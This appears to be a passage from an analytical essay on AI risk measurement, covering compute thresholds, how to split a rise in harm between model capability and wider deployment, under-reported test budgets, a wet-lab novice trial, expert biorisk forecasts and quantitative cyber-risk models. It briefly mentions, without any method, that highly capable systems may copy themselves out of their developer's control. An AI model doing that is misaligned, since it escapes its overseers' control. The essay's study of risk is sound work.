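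Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold of 10²⁵. If running the model for longer improves its results as much as a fivefold increase in training would, it performs like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. The training record stays the same, and the regulator can't know in advance which customers will pay for longer runs.

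Ord distinguishes this from running a model as part of training, for example to produce data for its successor. The effect of that use on regulation is less clear. A regulator could count the computation towards the threshold, since the developer uses it before release.

Even as a first filter, which is how Koessler and colleagues would use it, a compute threshold has to catch the models that need a closer look, and it may miss a small model with a large inference budget. The European Commission can still designate such a model by other criteria, provided somebody tells it what the model can do.

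McFadyen and colleagues' results support a better reply. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. If a model needs good training before it can use a long run well, run-time computation adds to training but doesn't fully replace it. Training computation would then still be a useful warning sign, particularly for very small models, which probably can't make up the difference at any affordable price.

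I think Ord is right about models just below the threshold, where even a modest gain from longer runs matters. The Carnegie Endowment's objection to rules on models goes further, because a system built from several models has no single training figure to compare with the threshold.

### More use and more capability

Capability and deployment also affect each other over months and years. People choose systems that work well and give them more to do. A bookkeeper who has watched an assistant handle 2,000 invoices without a mistake may raise its payment limit. OpenAI first launched Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to reach all of ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days.

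More capable systems can also spread without their developers' consent. Sharkey and colleagues note that expensive and highly capable systems are likely targets for theft, and are more likely than weaker ones to be able to copy themselves out of the developer's control. But greater capability can also reduce deployment, because developers may respond to it by restricting access, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

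Deployment can also increase capability. Customers' payments help buy computers and hire researchers for the next model. The developer learns from customers' conversations where the current model fails, and can train on some of them if its terms allow it. Companies also improve their harnesses for commercial products, and a better harness raises the capability that testers measure.

These links make it hard to say afterwards what caused a rise in harm. A product with 100 million uses a year and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each use would cause about 100 harmful events a year. If the company installs a more capable model that doubles the chance of harm, and uses rise to 300 million, the total would be about 600. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, capability accounts for 39% of the rise and wider use for 61%.

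But if uses would have grown only to 150 million without the new model, the product would have caused 150 events. The new model then multiplied the total by four, including a doubling from the customers it attracted, and its share of the rise is 77%. Someone could also start the calculation a year earlier and credit last year's customers with funding the model. The event counts are the same in every version.

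Comparisons of capability over time can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web reports that many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than thirteen.

Keeping the test conditions fixed only partly solves this problem. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress on hacking tasks, so that it can compare old results with new ones. It says the limit understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Raising the limits on computation also changes how fast the best models appear to improve, according to a summary of a later AISI study.

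### What a threshold result has to state

A statement that a model is "below the threshold" is incomplete without a description of the tools, budget and harness that the testers used. AISI's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of a complete statement. With 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up, the model should succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that are similar to the ones AISI tested and take an expert 16 minutes.

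Many published results leave out the token and cost limits used in testing. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of test results and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. When a model scores poorly in such a test, readers can't tell whether the model is weak or the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets, which would also show whether the model was still improving when the test ended.

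For a decision about safety, the range should include what a plausible attacker could afford, which changes with token prices. If tokens became ten times cheaper, $10 would buy about 500 million instead of 50 million. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling, the model in AISI's example would go from 30% to about 48%, assuming the trend continued that far. A company that had judged the model safe at 30% would have to reassess it, even though the model and the attacker's budget in dollars had not changed.

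Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, and say a new system prompt may justify one too. Customers change their prompts every day, so testing every change is unrealistic. A developer could instead publish a list of changes that would trigger a new test. The list might include adding a tool that runs code, using a harness that keeps more of the model's reasoning, greatly increasing the budget, or training the model further.

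That doesn't work for a model people can download, because they can make all of these changes without telling the developer. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need to test the model with the best tools and the largest budget that people are likely to give it over the years they use it.

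## Estimating the two contributions separately

Once testers have stated the conditions of a test, they can fairly compare an old model with a new one, or a restricted service with an open one. They can't use the formula H = N × a × s × L to work out what percentage of the harm comes from the model and what percentage from its use, because the formula multiplies its factors together. Even a rise in harm can be divided between the model and its use in several equally correct ways.

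### One rise in harm, several correct answers

Suppose a company replaces its old model with a more capable one and also opens the service to many more people. The harm, in millions of dollars a year, is:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 10 |
| New model | 4 | 40 |

The new model multiplies harm by four and wide use multiplies it by ten, so together they raise it from 1 to 40.

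If the company changes the model first, the new model adds 3 to the initial harm of 1, and wider use then adds 36. If the company opens the service first, wider use adds 9 and the new model then adds 30. Harm rises from 1 to 40 either way, but capability accounts for 8% of the rise in the first case and 77% in the second.

The two answers differ because each attributes the combined effect of the two changes to whichever change comes second. The new model alone would have added 3, and wide use alone would have added 9. The other 27 appears only when both changes happen.

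One compromise is to average the two orders, which attributes 16.5 of the 39 (about 42%) to capability and 22.5 to deployment. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and here it splits the 27 equally between the two. Another compromise is to use the logarithmic scale from earlier, which gives capability a slightly smaller share, about 38%, and deployment about 62%, in either order.

Which number to use depends on the decision. A company with a narrow service that is considering only a better model needs the $3 million figure, the harm that model would add each year. A regulator assessing the finished product needs to know that going back to the old model would prevent $30 million of harm a year and going back to narrow use would prevent $36 million. These add up to more than the whole rise because either step removes the harm that requires both the new model and wide access.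 If losing the new model would cost customers $20 million and losing wide access would cost them $35 million, the regulator should withdraw the model, for a net gain of $10 million instead of $1 million. Both compromises give deployment the larger share of the rise, but the regulator's choice depends on how much harm each step prevents and how much it costs customers.

The average is useful for dividing the cost of the extra harm. If one company built the model and another deployed it, the builder could pay $16.5 million and the deployer $22.5 million without arguing about who acted first. This split is a convention about fairness, though, and doesn't show what caused the harm.

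Logarithmic shares are best for describing trends, since they compare rates of growth. They don't convert into dollars, and they fail when a cell contains zero. For example, if a new model makes possible an attack that nobody could carry out before, the earlier harm from that attack was zero, so the proportional increase is infinite.

### Holding one factor still

Evaluators can measure the effect of deployment by running one model with different access rules or safeguards, as long as these changes don't affect how well the model can do the task. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to find that the software and instructions around ChatGPT can make a break-in over 100 times less likely. To measure the effect of capability, evaluators can run several models under the same conditions. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute gives every model the same token limit.

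Two such comparisons can fill in the 1, 4 and 10 in the table. The 40 is then a prediction that assumes the factors multiply, which could be wrong. For example, wide use of the new model might frighten companies into improving their defences, so that the real figure is 25. The new model then multiplies harm by four in narrow use but only by 2.5 in wide use. Even the logarithmic share then depends on the order of the changes. Capability's share is 43% if it changes first and 28% if it changes second. Anyone who wants to divide up the harm should therefore try to measure all four cells.

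Testers can estimate the two contributions to the chance of success, s, separately in a laboratory by running an old and a new model against the same simulated network, each with and without safeguards. The number of people who would try to misuse a model is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what people do after a release.

A staggered release would help separate the effect of wider access from that of a more capable model. If a developer opened a service in one country in March and offered the same model in a similar country in June, the difference in reported fraud between the two countries during April and May would give an estimate of the effect of access. The estimate would probably be too low, because criminals in the first country can also defraud people in the second. Comparing one year with the next is usually worse, because models and their use change together.

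### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the design. The 153 participants had eight weeks and all the necessary materials, but minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

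The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It was 5.2% in the group with language models and 6.6% in the group with only the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The trial isolates what a model adds well, because access was assigned at random and everything else was the same. But very few people succeeded. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have nearly tripled a beginner's chance of success or cut it by about 80%. The trial is decent evidence against a tenfold improvement, but it can't rule out a doubling. It also provides little evidence about newer models or about people who already have laboratory training.

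Tests on a computer give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited bioscience training perform at or above expert level. Both results can be right, because explaining a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. But a regulator who saw only the computer results could easily conclude that beginners were now as dangerous as experts.

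### What experts expect for biological risk

No experiment can measure how much AI changes the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

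The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

However, the 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 with no conditions attached, not an estimate for a world without that capability, so it should already include some chance that AI does well on the test. If an expert puts that chance at 10%, the risk without the capability must be about 0.17%, because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% gives the overall 0.3%. The capability would then multiply this expert's estimate by nine instead of five.

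A separate question dealt with safeguards. The median expert estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of their most advanced models closed and protected those models against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The capability adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about nine tenths of that increase.

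These estimates lend some support to the view that danger depends on deployment, but they leave out the risk with safeguards and without AI. Order screening would also stop some people who never use AI, so the safeguards might lower the baseline risk from 0.3% to, for example, 0.2%. The AI capability would then double the risk with safeguards in place and roughly quadruple it without them. If the baseline stayed at 0.3%, the capability would raise the risk by only a third with safeguards in place. The 0.4% estimate also combines the effects of AI companies' measures and a law about a different industry, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

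The experts underestimated how quickly AI's capability would grow. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them in April 2025.

Forecasts of the Active Site trial were wrong in the other direction, overestimating how much language models would help beginners in the lab. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, and the median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would succeed, compared with 12% of the other group. The virologists did worst, with forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did best, but they still expected 16% and 8%. A different group of forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on a test. The questions were different,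 but together the errors suggest that even specialists find it hard to predict practical effects from test scores.

People who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for their estimate if a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median for that scenario was 0.7%, up from 0.3%.

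If the whole risk were proportional to beginners' laboratory skills, a fivefold improvement in those skills would have raised it from 0.3% to 1.5%. The median forecast of 0.7% fits better with a third of the risk depending on those skills, because 0.2% that stays fixed plus five times 0.1% is 0.7%. The fixed part could include laboratory accidents and attacks by people who are already skilled. This is a rough reading, since the median of many people's forecasts needn't follow the logic of any one person's. Still, it shows why a large gain in a measured skill may produce a much smaller increase in risk.

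*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates risk from a capability result using a simple model based on past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also had a significant effect in a study of operational risk. The yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic.

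That figure for deaths matters as much as the probability. If the average epidemic killed 200,000 people instead, the same rise in probability would mean only about 1,000 expected deaths a year. The paper describes all its forecasts as highly uncertain.

### Cyberattacks in four factors

Researchers have more data on cybercrime than on bioterrorism, and have used it to build more detailed models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. Its four factors are nearly the same as those in the formula: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.

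The estimates cover each factor in three situations: attackers get no real benefit from AI, they have the best AI of late 2025, or they have an AI that can solve every task in two sets of hacking tests. Estimators judged how the ability to solve harder tasks would change each factor. A computer then drew random values from their ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

Murray and colleagues divide the change in harm among its factors using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale. Because harm is the product of the factors, each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of the growth in harm. If AI multiplied the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts per attacker by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.25, harm would be 4.5 times as large. On the logarithmic scale, the chance of success would account for 46% of the increase, the number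 of attackers for 27%, damage for 15% and attempts per attacker for 12%. In the study's results, no factor was the most important in all nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was not the most important in any.

These percentages show how capability leads to harm. Every change in the models begins with a more capable AI, including the increase in attackers, since better AI lets people attempt attacks that used to be beyond them. The percentages for the number of attackers and attempts therefore don't measure deployment's contribution.

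*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to target 17 organisations with data extortion in one month. Without the agent, the criminal might have attacked nobody, attacked two organisations, or attacked all 17 and failed. AI could therefore have raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the chance of success, and the incident alone can't show which.

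Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access to the AI, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards. They therefore can't estimate the effect of deployment, which would require varying who can use the AI. They suggest that later versions could include the chance that an attacker gets access.

The chance that an attacker can use the AI should multiply only the harm that AI adds, because attackers who can't use it can still attack without it. If attacks cause $100 million of harm without AI and $300 million when everyone has it, safeguards that keep out 80% of attackers would reduce the total to $140 million, which is the original $100 million plus 20% of the added $200 million. Multiplying the full $300 million by 20% would give $60 million, which is less than the harm without any AI.

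The estimates are fragile. Nine human experts judged the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers. On the scenario both groups judged, Claude's estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as Claude's.

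Estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because Claude's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Claude's ranges were also narrower than those for attacks without AI, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. A change in how an estimator expresses uncertainty can therefore look like a change in danger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for identifying which factor people disagree about.

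### A network that includes defences

The four-factor models largely leave out how defenders might react. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that includes defences. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. In their phishing example, the variables include how easily criminals can get a model, how sophisticated its messages are and how well countermeasures work.

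In an invented example, an ordinary phishing email succeeds 2% of the time against a company with a weak filter and 0.5% of the time against one with a strong filter. An email written by AI succeeds 8% of the time against the weak filter and 4% against the strong one. AI multiplies the chance of success by four in the first case and by eight in the second, so no single multiplier for capability fits both. A network can handle this because it can store a separate probability for each combination of email type and filter strength.

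Analysts can then use the network to compare interventions. If half of all companies have strong filters, AI-written emails succeed 6% of the time on average. Giving every company a strong filter would reduce the success rate to 4%. Keeping the AI away from criminals, so that they went back to ordinary emails, would reduce it to 1.25%. Jackson and colleagues want to use networks this way to find out which advance in AI would do most to push risk over a threshold and which defence would lower it most, neither of which requires dividing the harm into shares.

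A realistic network needs many probabilities. If five variables, each with four levels, point to a sixth, someone has to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that experts often disagree about how serious the threats are. Security companies' reports are a major source, but the companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand. People would also have to keep revising the network, including its arrows, as attackers and defenders changed their methods.

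### How far to trust the models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) describes what still doesn't work in risk modeling, based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the people who developed the four-factor models and the Bayesian network worked on it. The paper calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", which is the distinction safety engineers make between a hazard and a risk.

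The laboratory trial supports this, since good results on computer tasks didn't lead to a detectable advantage at the bench. But capability can be only a source of risk in this sense and still contribute a lot to the harm. The new model in the table at the start, for example, quadruples it.

One weakness of these methods, which the paper acknowledges, is that most current models treat their uncertain quantities as independent. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Assuming independence makes the results look more precise than they are. Suppose each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine. If they all go in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81. Estimating the links between factors is laborious, because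 ten factors form 45 pairs.

Data are also scarce. Incident records often omit which AI tools an attacker used, if any. As more attackers use AI, it is getting harder to observe what they would have achieved without it, so data for the "old model" row of the table may have to come from trials with recruited volunteers.

Where data are missing, modellers rely on judgement. Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant field, and those who do are busy. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine. A language model can provide estimates much more cheaply, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns of circularity, because the tool producing the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

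The hardest problem is checking whether a risk model is right when there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to compare it with. Waiting for more evidence wouldn't help much. If the yearly risk of a major epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the yearly risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the higher one is five times as large.

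Researchers can still check parts of a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing the model's estimate for one step with the result of a controlled trial of that step. The Active Site trial provided a similar check on forecasters, whose estimate of 27% was about five times too high.

The paper also recommends building several models on different assumptions and seeing where their results agree. For example, one model might estimate that three safeguards would prevent $50 million, $20 million and $5 million of harm a year, while another might estimate $5 million, $2 million and $500,000. If the safeguards cost the same, a company that can afford only one should choose the first, whichever model is right. If that safeguard costs $10 million a year, though, it prevents more harm than it costs only under the first model.
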